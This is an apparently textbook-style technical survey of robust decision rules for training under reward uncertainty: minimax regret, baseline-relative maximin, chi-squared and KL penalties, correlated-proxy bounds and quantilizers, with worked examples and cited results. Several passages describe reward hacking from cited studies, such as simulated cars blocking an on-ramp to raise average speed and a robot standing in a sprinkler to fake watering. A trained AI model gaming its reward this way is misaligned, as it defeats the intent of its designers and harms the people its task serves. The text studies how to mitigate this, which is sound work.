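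*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) restates a theorem that links Bewley's ranking to maximin: filling the ranking's gaps cautiously gives maximin expected utility. Here, "cautiously" means preferring a certain outcome to an uncertain one unless the uncertain one is unanimously at least as good. For reward functions, a certain outcome would be a policy with the same value under all of them, like S. But adding 2 to R3 would make S's value under R3 differ from its value under the others, so maximin again needs a common zero point, which Bewley's rule does not.

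Bewley's rule does not need a common scale either. Adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number never changes whether one policy beats another under it. New options also don't affect whether a given alternative beats the status quo. But the rule often gives no answer when several alternatives beat the status quo, and a single reward function can block a change that would be an improvement under all the others. If S is the status quo, the trainer has to keep it because H is 1 point worse under R3, even though H is 4 points better under R1 and 3 points better under R2. The protection also depends entirely on the status quo. If E is already deployed, the rule keeps E, despite its value of −20 under R3, because neither H nor S beats it under R1.

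## Finding minimax-regret policies and choosing the next question

A table of regrets is only practical for a handful of policies and reward functions. A task with 10 situations and 5 actions in each has almost 10 million policies, not counting those that randomise, and the feedback usually leaves infinitely many reward functions possible. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) showed how to find a minimax-regret policy in such a task without listing them all. A trainer can also use the calculation to decide which question to ask people next.

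### Policies as visitation frequencies

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a task with many steps. It consists of states, actions, a distribution over starting states, the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count less.

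The visitation frequency f(s, a) is the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t of a visit. To get the policy's value, multiply each frequency by the reward and add up:

V = sum of r(s, a)·f(s, a), or r·f for short.

With γ = 0.95, for example, the frequencies add up to 20. A policy that spends a quarter of this total on an action with a reward of 2 gets 5 × 2 = 10 from it. A language model that gives one response per prompt is the one-step case, where each frequency is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt.

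A policy's value is therefore linear in the reward function. The frequencies also obey linear equations, because the number of visits to a state equals the number of starts there plus the discounted number of arrivals. Any non-negative frequencies that satisfy these equations belong to some policy.

Each answer adds a linear constraint on the reward, which cuts away part of the uncertainty set. For example, if a person prefers behaviour with frequencies f to behaviour with frequencies g, then r·f ≥ r·g. Regan and Boutilier mostly study a simpler kind of question, "Is r(s, a) at least b?" They suggest rephrasing it as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, because people find it hard to put numbers on their preferences.

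Comparisons alone would leave this set unbounded. If r satisfies r·f ≥ r·g, then so does 1,000r, and every regret under 1,000r is 1,000 times as large. The method therefore starts by assuming upper and lower limits on the rewards.

### A worked example

Suppose the reward for a cleaning robot is w times its speed score plus (1 − w) times its tidiness score. The owner's answers so far put w between 0.2 and 0.8, and the robot has three policies:

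| Policy | Speed, tidiness | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10, 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Tidy | 0, 10 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Balanced | 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Balanced has the lowest maximum regret, 2, which it reaches at both ends of the range. Mixing policies can't improve on this. The best values at the two ends add up to 16, but no policy or mixture gets a total of more than 12 across both ends. Its regrets at the two ends therefore add up to at least 4, so at least one of them is 2 or more.

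Now the owner says that Fast is better than Tidy, which means 10w ≥ 10(1 − w), so w is at least 0.5. Balanced still has a regret of 2 at w = 0.8. Fast now has a maximum regret of 1, at w = 0.5, where it is worth 5 and Balanced is worth 6. Using Fast two thirds of the time and Balanced one third of the time gives a regret of 2/3 at both ends of the new range, so the owner's answer has reduced the achievable regret from 2 to 2/3.

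### Alternating between two problems

The task is to find a policy f and the smallest number δ such that r·g − r·f ≤ δ for every reward function r in the uncertainty set and every rival policy g. Checking only the corners of the set is enough, but there are usually far too many. If 50 rewards each have their own upper and lower limits, the set has 2^50 corners, or about a million billion.

Regan and Boutilier's method, called constraint generation, builds up a short list of the pairs of reward function and rival that matter:

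1. The master problem finds the policy with the smallest largest regret, counting only the pairs on the list so far.
2. The subproblem takes this policy and searches the whole uncertainty set for the reward function and rival that give it the largest regret.
3. If this regret is no larger than the master problem's figure, the policy is a minimax-regret policy and the search stops. Otherwise, the new pair goes on the list and the master problem runs again.

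For the robot, suppose the list starts with w = 0.8 and Fast as the rival. Solving the master problem gives Fast, which has no regret at w = 0.8. Solving the subproblem shows that Fast has a regret of 6 at w = 0.2, where Tidy is the best rival. With both pairs on the list, the master problem gives Balanced, with a regret of 2. The subproblem then gives no regret above 2, so the search ends with only two values of w on the list.

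The master problem gives a lower bound on the achievable regret, and the subproblem gives the most that the current policy could lose. A trainer can therefore stop early and know how far from optimal the policy might be. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, the gap between the two values shrank quickly at first.

The master problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The subproblem is much harder because it multiplies two unknowns, the reward function and the rival policy, and so isn't linear. Regan and Boutilier solve it with a yes-or-no variable for every pair of state and action, which is feasible only for small tasks. Letting these variables take fractional values made the calculation far faster, and the resulting error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

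Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, report a proof by Xu and Mannor that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the reward is uncertain. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. A maximin policy is easier to find, because linear programming is enough for the same kind of uncertainty set.

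One shortcut is to solve the task step by step, as planners do when they know the reward. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) imagine an adversary who picks new costs at each step after seeing the action. This overstates the regret when costs are linked, because the adversary can combine costs that can't occur together. They reduce the error by letting the adversary change the costs only every few steps.

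They also present the step-by-step method as exact when the costs of different actions are independent, but it can't be exact if policies may randomise. Suppose each of two actions costs either 0 or 1. Tossing a coin to choose between them has an expected regret of at most ½, since at most one action can be worse than the other. But an adversary who sees the toss before setting the costs can always cause a regret of 1.

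In *Sampling Based Approaches for Minimizing Regret in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes (MDPs)*, Ahmed, Varakantham and colleagues (2017) also allow for uncertain transition probabilities. They draw a sample of complete decision processes and minimise the largest regret over the sample. On their two test problems, minimising a simpler, short-sighted version of regret gave better results than approximating regret directly.

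### Nondominated policies

A policy is nondominated if it is optimal under at least one reward function in the uncertainty set. All three of the robot's policies are nondominated because Tidy is best when w is below 0.4, Balanced when it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and Fast when it is above 0.6. A policy with scores of 5 and 5 would be dominated.

The trainer only has to consider nondominated rivals in the subproblem, because the rival that gives the largest regret is always optimal under the reward function paired with it. If the trainer has a list of the nondominated policies, the hard subproblem splits into one small linear program per rival g, which finds the reward function r in the set that maximises r·g − r·f. The largest of these maxima gives the next pair of rival and reward function. In tests on tasks with 3 to 7 states, this took about a tenth of the time of the 2009 method. Xu and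 Mannor had proposed putting the whole list into one large linear program, but that program took more than 100 seconds for tasks with over 1,000 nondominated policies.

To build the list, Regan and Boutilier start with the optimal policy for any one reward function. They then change the action that a policy on the list takes in a single state, and search for a reward function under which the changed policy beats everything on the list. If they find one, they add the policy that is optimal for that reward function. They prove that if no such change exists for any policy on the list, the list is complete.

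The length of the list depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward. For tasks with 64 states, the averages were:

| Reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states matters much less. With a small, fixed number of reward parameters, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11.

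A partial list of policies is often good enough. If, for each reward function in the set, the list contains a policy within ε of optimal, then the calculation understates the minimax regret by at most ε, and the chosen policy's largest regret is within 2ε of the smallest possible. For tasks with 256 states and 6 reward parameters, the first 500 policies brought the error in the minimax regret below 2%. Finding them took less than two hours, and each regret calculation then took under half a second.

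These methods suit a reward that is a weighted sum of a few known features. A reward model for a language model is a neural network with millions or billions of parameters, so it is infeasible to list every policy that is optimal for some setting of those parameters.

### Asking the question that reduces regret most

A trainer can use regret to choose which question to ask. In the robot example, asking the owner to compare Fast with Tidy leaves a regret of 2/3 whichever way the owner answers. Asking about Fast and Balanced first would reveal whether w is at least 0.6. If it is, Fast is certainly best and the regret falls to 0. If not, the trainer's best option is a 50:50 mixture of Tidy and Balanced, with a regret of 1. To minimise regret in the worst case, the trainer should therefore ask about Fast and Tidy first.

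If the owner prefers Fast, comparing Fast with Balanced is then enough to choose a policy, because the better of the two is optimal for every remaining w. The trainer can make this choice without knowing whether w is, say, 0.6 or 0.8.

Maximin gives much less guidance here. Balanced is worth 6 whatever w is, and it remains the maximin choice after the first answer. The answer therefore has no value under maximin, because it doesn't raise the guaranteed value.

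Working out the effect of every possible question takes too long in larger tasks, so Regan and Boutilier use a rule of thumb. For each pair of state and action, they multiply the gap between the upper and lower limits on its reward by the larger of its visitation frequencies under the current policy and that policy's worst-case rival. They ask about the pair with the largest product, and set b to the middle of the gap so that either answer halves it. Asking about a reward that neither policy collects wouldn't help, because that reward can't affect the regret between them. They stop asking once the largest regret is acceptably small.

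They tested this on 20 random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, giving 50 unknown rewards, using simulated answers that were always correct. On average, the method found a policy close to the true optimum after fewer than 50 questions, and needed fewer than 100 to prove that its policy was optimal. By then the reward ranges still had 68% of their initial total width. Always halving the widest range cut this width to 16%, but reduced regret more slowly. The regret method even beat the maximin methods on guaranteed value after the first few questions, because it asked about rewards that mattered more.

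A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs, while the questions chosen with maximin covered 68%.

*Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) combines questioning with a short list of nondominated policies. Each answer shrinks the uncertainty set, so some policies on the list become dominated and can be replaced with new ones without slowing the calculation. The test case was a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, where a carer's answers would determine 12 unknown reward parameters. When the list was updated between questions, about 12 simulated answers cut the largest regret to 20% of its starting level, and about 60 were enough to find the optimal policy. With a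 fixed list, reaching 20% took almost 35 questions, and regret stopped falling at about 18%.

People make mistakes, and a single wrong answer can remove the true reward function from the uncertainty set. Suppose the robot owner's true w is 0.3, but the owner wrongly says that Fast is better than Tidy. The owner then correctly says that Balanced is better than Fast, and the method picks Balanced and calculates its regret as 0, although Tidy would have been better by 1. Regan and Boutilier list noisy answers as future work.

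### When the available policies change

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that a guarantee of small regret for one set of policies generally doesn't hold for another. They wanted to learn how people weigh six outcomes of the US system for allocating donor hearts, such as life years gained and survival on the waiting list. They needed weights that would remain useful as the possible policies changed with the supply of donors and with medical practice.

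In the robot example, suppose the owner's answers have put w between 0.6 and 0.8, so that Fast has no regret. A new policy then becomes available with a speed score of 0 and a tidiness score of 24. At w = 0.6 it is worth 9.6, against 6 for Fast, but at w = 0.8 it is worth only 4.8, against 8. Fast's largest regret rises from 0 to 3.6, and even the best mixture has a regret of about 1.7, so questions that were not worth asking before become useful.

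Regan and Boutilier measure regret against every possible policy, so this objection doesn't apply to their basic setting unless the task changes. It also applies when the trainer can only measure regret against the policies found so far, as is usual with large models.

Zilberstein and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the problem, which is to scale the true weights u and the estimated weights û to length 1 and measure regret against every conceivable combination of outcomes of length 1. The regret is then 1 − û·u, which equals half the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Keeping it below 0.00125 ensures that the estimated weights are within 0.05 of the true ones, whatever policies become available later. But the trainer has to learn all the weights accurately, and can no longer ignore those that don't affect the current choice.

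In simulations with six outcomes, the team's method, which narrows down the weights directly, needed fewer questions than minimax regret to reach the same accuracy. With 26 real people, it needed an average of about 40 questions per person, with a range of 17 to 74. The learned weights then correctly predicted 76% of the answers to 10 further questions per person, or 80% excluding answers of "too close to call". Treating human answers as exact constraints is therefore risky. The method can instead allow a margin of error, taking a preference for one option to mean only that it isn't worse than the other by more than a small amount δ.

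### Repairing a reward function where it fails

Asking about the places where a policy's behaviour matters doesn't require an exact regret calculation. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed, hand-written reward function. In one of their simulations, the reward is the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learn to block a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles can't join and slow the traffic.

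Their method trains a policy on the current reward function and collects comparisons between the policy's behaviour and that of a reference policy. It learns a correction from these comparisons, adds it to the original reward, and trains again. The feedback therefore covers the behaviour that optimisation has just produced.

A wrong ranking can be corrected by raising the score of the better behaviour or lowering that of the worse one. The method tends to lower the worse one's score, and mostly leaves the original reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly. This suits rewards whose main fault is scoring bad behaviour too highly, though the method also worked on rewards where that wasn't the main fault.

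The team tested the method on traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a small grid world, using simulated preferences and three training runs per method. The final policy was better than the reference policy in all four. After two rounds of correction, the method outperformed every alternative except in traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. It also did well with a random reference policy, which suggests the reference mainly needs to provide a useful contrast.

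Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues bound total regret over all rounds of questioning, not the largest regret over an uncertainty set. The bounds apply to a version of their method that sometimes compares the two most informative policies, a step that was too hard to compute in the experiments. For the version they tested, they prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This proof assumes that people judge behaviour by its regret and answer every possible comparison between the two policies without error.

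The repaired rewards also didn't always withstand further optimisation. Longer training gave equal or better results for traffic and the pandemic, but eventually made the insulin policy worse.

### Regret over training environments

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, apply the same rule to uncertainty about which environments the agent will face later, rather than about the true reward, which they assume is available throughout training.

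Their problem is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Suppose a simulated mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese, which in training is nearly always in the top left corner. The mouse may learn to go to that corner even when the cheese is somewhere else. The reward is correct, but the situations that would expose the wrong goal are too rare during training.

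If such situations make up a fraction α of training and returns lie between 0 and 1, failing in all of them lowers the average return by at most α. The team proves that training that stops within ε of the best average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if α is no larger than ε. By contrast, any policy within ε of minimax regret over environments has a regret of at most ε in every environment considered.

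This strong guarantee depends on the agent seeing which environment it is in. The mouse can see where the cheese is, so one policy can act optimally in every maze and the minimax regret is zero. An agent with an uncertain reward function can't see which function is right. In the cleaning example, no policy is optimal for every w between 0.2 and 0.8, so some regret remains until the owner answers more questions.

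The experiments compared ordinary training on random mazes with training in which an adversary selects mazes where the agent's regret seems high. The team used three kinds of maze and varied the share of revealing ones:

- With cheese usually in the corner, ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless about 10% of the mazes were revealing. Every regret-based method succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with fewer.
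- With cheese usually on a dish, ordinary training already succeeded at 1%.
- With keys to collect and chests to open, ordinary training again needed about 10%. One regret-based method did even worse when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own experience.

The keys and chests caused trouble because the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the adversary underestimated the best possible return in the revealing mazes. When the team supplied the exact best return, the most flexible method succeeded in all three settings, even when only 0.001% of mazes were revealing. If no mazes are revealing, the adversary has to be able to create revealing ones by editing others.

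Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable, and note that real reward functions may be wrong in these rare situations. With a learned reward model, the adversary would look for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the highest achievable score. Some of those highest scores would be errors, and training would teach the agent to exploit them.

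## Guarantees measured against a trusted policy

A baseline-relative rule compares each policy with an acceptable reference policy π₀ that the trainer already has, which maximin and minimax regret do not do. The improvement of a policy π under a reward function R is V(π, R) − V(π₀, R). The rule chooses the policy whose smallest improvement across the uncertainty set is largest. Keeping π₀ always gives an improvement of 0, so the chosen policy is at least as good as π₀ under every reward function in the set.

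Take S, the policy that gives short answers, as the reference. Suppose half the questions are factual, and all three reward functions agree that adding a source to a factual answer is worth 2 points. Policy F is the same as S except that it adds these sources, so its value is 4 under each function. The improvements over S are:

| Policy | R1 | R2 | R3 | Smallest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
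| E | 7 | 6 | −23 | −23 |
| H | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| F | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule picks F, which differs from the reference only where the reward functions agree. Minimax regret still picks H, even though H is worse than S under R3.

Adding a constant to R3 raises the values of π and π₀ equally, so the improvement, like regret, stays the same. The baseline-relative rule is in effect maximin with the zero point of every reward function set at the reference policy's value. Unlike the benchmark for regret, the reference doesn't change when the optimiser finds a new policy. Minimax regret selected the string of nonsense to which R3 wrongly gives 1,000. That string doesn't affect the other policies' improvements over S, and its own smallest improvement is −3, so the baseline-relative rule doesn't select it.

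Scale does not affect whether a policy improves on the reference, which is the only comparison Bewley's status-quo rule needs. Scale still matters when choosing among several policies that all improve on the reference.

### Two early versions

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, studied an apprentice that watches an expert without seeing the reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. They treated the problem as a game in which one player picks the policy and the other picks the weights.

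Suppose the expert scores 6 on speed and 4 on comfort, and more of either is better. Policy A scores 10 and 5, and policy B scores 5 and 9. A beats the expert by at least 1 whatever the weights are, while B could lose by 1 if only speed matters. Using A two thirds of the time and B one third beats the expert by 7/3 on both features, so it guarantees that improvement for every set of weights.

The algorithm finds such mixtures by repeatedly solving ordinary planning problems. It starts with equal weights on the features, finds the best policy for those weights, shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert, and repeats. It returns a mixture of all the policies it found. In the example, it starts with A, switches to B once comfort has more than 5/9 of the weight, and then alternates between the two. Syed and Schapire guarantee that, with enough examples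 of the expert's behaviour, the resulting policy is nearly as good as the expert's, and they show that it can be substantially better.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, applied the rule to uncertainty about how the environment responds to actions, with a known limit on the model's error. They compare the new policy with the baseline under the same model. Suppose the baseline is worth 10 under one possible model and 4 under another, while a new policy is worth 12 and 5. The new policy is better by at least 1 under both models, but a trainer who compared its lowest value, 5, with the baseline's highest, 10, would reject it. They found that their method improves on the baseline in states where the model is accurate and uses the baseline elsewhere.

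Their version is NP-hard, so they used an approximation, which still clearly outperformed standard methods in their tests. The problem is easier when only the rewards are uncertain. The reference policy's visitation frequencies are then fixed numbers, and subtracting them doesn't change the structure of the maximin problem, so linear programming can still solve it.

### How a worst case becomes a penalty

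When the uncertainty set is large, the trainer can't check the reward functions one by one. For some sets, a formula gives the worst-case reward function, and the robust rule then becomes ordinary optimisation with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

For each response, let L be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (L − 1)² over responses sampled from the reference policy. If the new policy always gives a response that the reference gives 2% of the time, then L is 50 for that response and 0 for the rest, so χ² = 1/0.02 − 1 = 49.

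Now let e be the amount by which the reward model overstates the true reward of a response. Moving from the reference to the new policy changes the average overstatement by

average over the reference policy's responses of (L − 1)·e.

Suppose the trainer knows only that the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is at most ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of products is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares, so this change is at most ε·√χ². The bound is reached when e is proportional to L − 1, meaning that the overstatements fall exactly on the responses that the new policy has made more likely. The smallest possible improvement is therefore

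gain in score − ε·√χ².

This derivation turns the earlier account of over-optimisation into an objective that a trainer can maximise, with a penalty that grows as the policy moves towards responses the reference policy rarely gives.

### Correlated proxies

A trainer may find it easier to judge how well the proxy tracks the true reward than how large its errors are. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the two have a correlation r > 0 over the situations and actions the reference policy produces. Elsewhere they can differ by any amount. The paper defines reward hacking as training on the proxy that yields a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy.

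Measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r)·(proxy gain − √(1 − r²)·√χ²).

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz step to the proxy minus r times the true reward. This difference has variance 1 + r² − 2r·r = 1 − r², so its average can rise by at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² when the policy changes. Rearranging this inequality gives the bound.

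Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, solve the maximin problem itself. Their uncertainty set contains every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy, with a fixed mean and spread on the reference policy's behaviour. Fixing the mean gives the reference the same value under all of them, so maximin here is the baseline-relative rule. The smallest true gain over this set is

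r·(proxy gain) − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

The true reward has a part that follows the proxy, with weight r, and a part uncorrelated with it, with weight √(1 − r²). The changes in probability also split into a part that follows the proxy, whose size is the proxy gain, and a remainder of size √(χ² − (proxy gain)²). The two parts that follow the proxy together give the first term. The second term comes from the worst case, in which the uncorrelated part of the true reward points directly against the remainder.

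Both bounds rise above zero at the same point, when

proxy gain / √χ² > √(1 − r²).

For r = 0.4, the right-hand side is √0.84, or about 0.92. The left-hand side is the correlation between L and the proxy over the reference policy's behaviour, so it can't exceed 1. A proxy with a correlation of 0.4 therefore guarantees improvement only for policies that raise probabilities almost in proportion to the proxy score.

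This is very restrictive. For one prompt with normally distributed scores, the ratio is 0.98 for best-of-2, 0.95 for best-of-3 and 0.91 for best-of-4, so the guarantee at r = 0.4 fails by best-of-4. Even best-of-2 guarantees a gain of only 0.11 standard deviations. With r = 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.44, and the guarantee holds until between best-of-50 and best-of-60.

The careful, passable and flashy responses from earlier illustrate the rule. The reference policy gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and over these responses the score has a correlation of 0.82 with true acceptability. With only three responses, just two reward functions have the required mean, spread and correlation. The true one assigns values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, while the other assigns 0.82, 0.63 and 1.60, which makes the flashy response the best. Always giving the flashy response maximises the score, but the formula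 gives a worst-case loss of 0.34. This loss occurs under the true function, where acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.40. The maximin policy gives the careful response about 94% of the time and the flashy one about 6%, and its value is 0.87 under both functions.

### Tests of the chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy with a penalty proportional to √χ². In tasks with many steps, they based the penalty on how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, rather than on its choice of action in each state, because small changes in action can add up. In their simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference in its actions, but glucose levels went far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no type of penalty based on actions alone can guarantee improvement in general. For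 a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

The proxy for traffic was average speed. The pandemic proxy left out political costs, and the glucose proxy favoured cheaper treatment. In a small grid world, a robot could earn proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs:

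| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.9 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| Chatbot | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

Training without a penalty always did much worse than the reference. The chi-squared penalty on visits did better than the reference in all five tasks, although its advantage over KL for the chatbot was within the variation between runs. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on visited states did better still, at −10.2. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a real trainer can't do, so the table shows each penalty at its best setting.

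### Tests of the maximin solution

Liu and colleagues compared their maximin method with Laidlaw's on versions of the same tasks. They chose r by the worst-case value of the resulting policy, without using the true reward, whereas the rival method again had its penalty tuned on the true reward. Worst-case gains are in standard deviations of reward under the reference policy:

| Task | r | Worst-case gain, chi-squared penalty | Worst-case gain, maximin | True reward, reference | True reward, chi-squared penalty | True reward, maximin |
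|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5.3 million | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −1.5 | −1.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

Maximin had a better worst case in every task and improved the true reward in all five, including the pandemic task, where the chi-squared penalty led to a lower true reward than the reference. But every worst-case gain is negative, so none of these policies was guaranteed to beat the reference. This is odd for a method that maximises the worst-case gain, because keeping the reference policy gives a gain of 0. In three of the tasks, training started from the reference, so it lowered the worst-case gain. Errors in estimating L are a likely cause.

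In large environments, both teams estimate L by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's visits from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original code gave this network too few updates. In the traffic task, its loss stayed at about 1.4, which is what guessing would produce (2·log 2 ≈ 1.39). The penalty was therefore unreliable, and the policy entered situations that the reference never visited, where L is infinite and neither bound applies.

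With many more updates, the loss fell below 0.2. The share of visits to situations the reference policy had not visited fell from 0.038% to 0.018% with the chi-squared penalty, and to zero with maximin. Training took 10 hours instead of 5 for traffic and 37 instead of 7 for glucose. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no unvisited situations, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed them.

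The worst-case figures in the table exclude such situations. For tomatoes, the chi-squared penalty with the better-trained network had a worst-case gain of −1.09, better than maximin's −1.37, but its policy entered unvisited situations about three times as often. Counting those situations, maximin has the better worst case only if their reward could fall below about −13,500 standard deviations. Whether a reward that low is plausible depends on the task and cannot be determined from the correlation assumption.

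Shrinking the uncertainty set can give a less pessimistic answer. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that, like Syed and Schapire's, allows only non-negative weights on known features. When they measured the worst case over the proxy's own features, the gains were 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. But the guarantee depended on having listed the right features. When they measured the worst case over the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked, the gains fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

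The results also depended heavily on r. Training the tomato policy with r = 0.7 instead of 0.4 gave a true reward of 0.16, far below the reference policy's 5.96.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes a simpler limit on optimisation. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions that the trainer trusts, such as the reference policy's responses. It ranks the actions by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. A q of 1 reproduces the base distribution, and a very small q approaches ordinary maximisation.

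Suppose actions can cause harm that the proxy ignores, and that this harm is never negative. Quantilizing multiplies an action's probability by at most 1/q, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q. If the reference policy gives a disastrous response one time in a million and q is 1%, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. If the reference policy does so one time in a hundred, the bound is 100%, which gives no protection.

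A minimax argument supports this design. Suppose the trainer knows only that the expected hidden cost under the base distribution is at most 1, and wants the new policy's expected cost to stay at or below 1/q whatever the cost function is. In the worst case, all the cost falls on the single action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, and the expected cost then equals that factor. So the trainer has to keep every probability ratio at or below 1/q. The quantilizer gets the highest proxy score possible under this cap by raising the probability of the best-scoring action to its limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

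Best-of-n also never increases a probability by more than a factor of n, so it has the same worst-case bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, but its average score is lower. With normally distributed scores, best-of-100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a quantilizer sampling from the top 1% averages 2.67.

In the three-response example, the top half by score contains all of the flashy responses and most of the careful ones. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gives the flashy response 4% of the time and has an average acceptability of 0.88, close to that of the maximin policy. With q = 0.02, it always gives the flashy response, and average acceptability falls to 0.40. The bound on hidden cost holds in both cases, but at q = 0.02 it allows that cost to increase 50-fold.

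The guarantee weakens quickly if a system quantilizes each step of a long task separately. With q = 0.1 over ten steps, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of 10 billion. Quantilizing complete plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over them.

Quantilizers, the chi-squared penalty and the KL penalty each protect against a different kind of error. The last column gives the distance for a policy that always gives a response with a reference probability of 2%:

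| What the trainer can bound on the reference policy's behaviour | Distance that limits the damage | Distance for the 2% response |
|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement, if never negative | Largest probability ratio | 50 |
| Average squared error | √χ² | 7 |
| Average of e^(error/β) | KL divergence | 3.9 |

The KL row follows from a standard inequality, which bounds the average error under the new policy by β times the KL divergence plus β times the logarithm of the average of e^(error/β) under the reference policy. A KL penalty is therefore also a worst-case rule, but for errors whose extreme values are exceptionally rare, and it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. If the new policy always gives a response that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, the KL divergence is only 13.8, while √χ² is 1,000.

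### Pessimistic estimates from comparisons

So far the trainer has had to assume something about the errors, such as a correlation, but with comparison data the trainer can instead estimate how uncertain each reward is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do this for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They fit the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula, keep all the weights close enough to the estimate given the amount of data, and choose the policy with the best worst-case value relative to a fixed reference point.

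Suppose people have compared answers A and B 10,000 times and preferred A in 60% of cases. The estimated difference in reward is then about 0.41, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.45. One person has also compared C with A and preferred C. The best-fitting reward model gives C as high a score as its limits allow, so maximising the score means choosing C. But a single comparison is consistent with C being about 1.8 worse than A. The guaranteed improvement over B is 0.37 for A and negative for C, so the pessimistic rule chooses A.

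The guarantee follows in three steps, provided the true reward is in the uncertainty set:

1. The chosen policy's true improvement over the reference is at least its smallest improvement over the set.
2. That is at least as large as the smallest improvement of any other policy π*, because the rule chose the policy for which it is largest.
3. The smallest improvement of π* falls short of its true improvement by at most the width of its range over the set.

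So the chosen policy can be worse than π* by at most the width of the range for π*. The comparisons therefore need to provide enough information about one good policy, but not about every policy the optimiser might consider. This requirement is called the coverage condition. If A is the best answer, the trainer loses at most 0.08 by being pessimistic, but the loss could be large if C is the best. Maximising the fitted reward requires good data on all the policies, because overestimating any of them can lead the trainer to choose it. Zhu and colleagues give a case where maximising the fitted reward keeps failing however much data the trainer collects, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n with n comparisons.

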